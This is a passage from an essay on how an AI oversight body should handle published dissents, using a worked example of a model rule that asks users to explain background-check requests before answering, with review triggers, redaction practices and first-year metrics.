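An unlimited duty to answer dissents could produce very long dissents and defensive replies, as it may have done at American commissions. The nine-member body therefore lets dissenters number up to three points and requires an answer to each. Even then, the answer could be a stock reply that thanks the dissenters for their contribution. No appeals court will throw out an AI company's rule because of such a reply, so the only sanction is publicity. The body can print "no answer" beside a point until someone answers it.

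The six members reply:

> We think it is fair to ask a person checking a landlord to add one sentence of explanation, because someone who is stalked may never recover. We accept the dissenters' test and will reconsider how the model refuses if most people leave without explaining.

The reply does not settle the argument about principle, but it turns the prediction into something that both sides have agreed to check.

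### Security-sensitive and commercial facts

If the company decides what to remove from a dissent, it can hide an embarrassing fact by calling it commercially sensitive, but dissenters who make that decision themselves may publish something dangerous without realizing it. The body could instead give the decision to an outside security specialist whom both sides choose in advance. The published text should show how much the specialist removed and why. The Federal Trade Commission did not do this when it blacked out parts of Chopra's dissent.

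Suppose the three members had described the signs the model uses to recognize a stalker. A stalker could use that passage to avoid detection, so removing it is reasonable. Suppose they had also given the exact number of background checks users request each day. A competitor might want that figure, but publishing a range instead would protect the company and still let readers see whether the problem affects thousands of people or millions.

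An audit body will sometimes receive a dissent that it can't safely publish at all, such as one explaining how to make a model help with a weapon. It can still publish the vote and report that there was a dissent. The full text should go to someone with the power to act, such as a regulator. The EU's AI Office already has to provide a secure channel for its panel's alerts, and a similar channel could carry dissents.

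### What reopens a decision

A dissent about facts can have an automatic trigger for review, because the members can agree beforehand on what to measure and which result would matter.

An audit body should act on some factual dissents immediately. If a member says the company skipped a promised safety test, an independent person could check the records within 30 days. Waiting a year might leave an unsafe model in use.

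Measurement can't settle a disagreement about values, such as whether adults should have to explain themselves, so the disagreement may last as long as the body does. If the losing side could demand a new vote whenever a member left, the rule would change with each appointment, and nobody could rely on it. But a body that never reconsiders may keep a rule long after its members and users have turned against it. The nine-member body reviews value dissents at each major revision of the specification, or earlier if four members ask, so the three dissenters need to persuade one colleague to get an earlier review.

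The published record puts the two kinds of disagreement side by side.

| | Objection on principle | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Adults should not have to explain a lawful request | Fewer than half of those refused will return with a reason |
| Reply | Asking for one sentence is fair, given the harm of stalking | The majority accepts the test |
| How to check | No test | 400 refusals chosen at random |
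| What reopens the rule | Next major revision, or a request from four members | A result below 50% after twelve months |

Above the table, the record gives the rule, the 6–3 vote and a note that the specialist removed 40 words about detecting stalkers.

### The review after twelve months

Outside reviewers examine 400 refusals and find that in 132 of them, or 33%, the user came back with a reason. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 28% and 38%, so the dissenters' prediction was right.

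This does not prove that the rule was wrong, since some of the people who left were presumably stalkers, and the majority wanted them to leave. The reviewers can't tell how many were, because the users who left didn't explain their requests. But the reviewers notice that the model refuses without telling users that a reason would help. Two of the six members of the original majority now want the model to ask for a reason before it refuses. They join the three dissenters, and the rule changes by five votes to four.

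The four members who lose write their own dissent, predicting that stalkers will learn to say they are checking a landlord. The original three publish a concurrence. They prefer the new rule to the old one but still think nobody should have to answer the question.

### Measuring whether the rule works

We can learn little about the dissent rule from one successful review. Suppose the body made 24 decisions in its first year and collected these figures.

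| Measure | First year | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent rate | 7 of 24 decisions (29%) | Near zero, though members say privately that they often disagree |
| Reply rate | 12 of 16 numbered points (75%) | Replies that don't address the point |
| Predictions borne out | 2 of the 6 tested so far (33%) | No better than chance over many tests |
| Changes made | 2 of 7 disputed rules | None over several years, even when predictions came true |

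None of these has an ideal value. A low dissent rate could mean real agreement or the kind of silence that the Federal Reserve's transcripts revealed. An anonymous yearly survey asking members how often they had joined a decision they disagreed with would help distinguish the two. A very high rate might come from one habitual dissenter.

The body should also test the majority's predictions and recheck a random sample of its unanimous decisions. Without those comparisons, it can't tell from the share of dissenters' predictions that came true whether dissents point to errors better than chance would. With only six tests, the 33% share is almost meaningless, since the long-run share could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The share also leaves out objections on principle, which make no predictions to test.

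The number of decisions a body later changes is also easy to misread. Dunoff and Pollack found little evidence that dissents on the three international courts later become majority rulings, though they found that dissents help the law develop. An AI body that rarely adopts its dissenters' rules may still write clearer rules because of their dissents. If it reversed most of its disputed decisions within a year, it would probably be voting too soon.

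The body could also compare how many dissenters and how many other members finish their terms. If the three who signed the dissent left within two years and the other six stayed, that would be a more serious warning than anything in the table, even if each departure had an innocent explanation.
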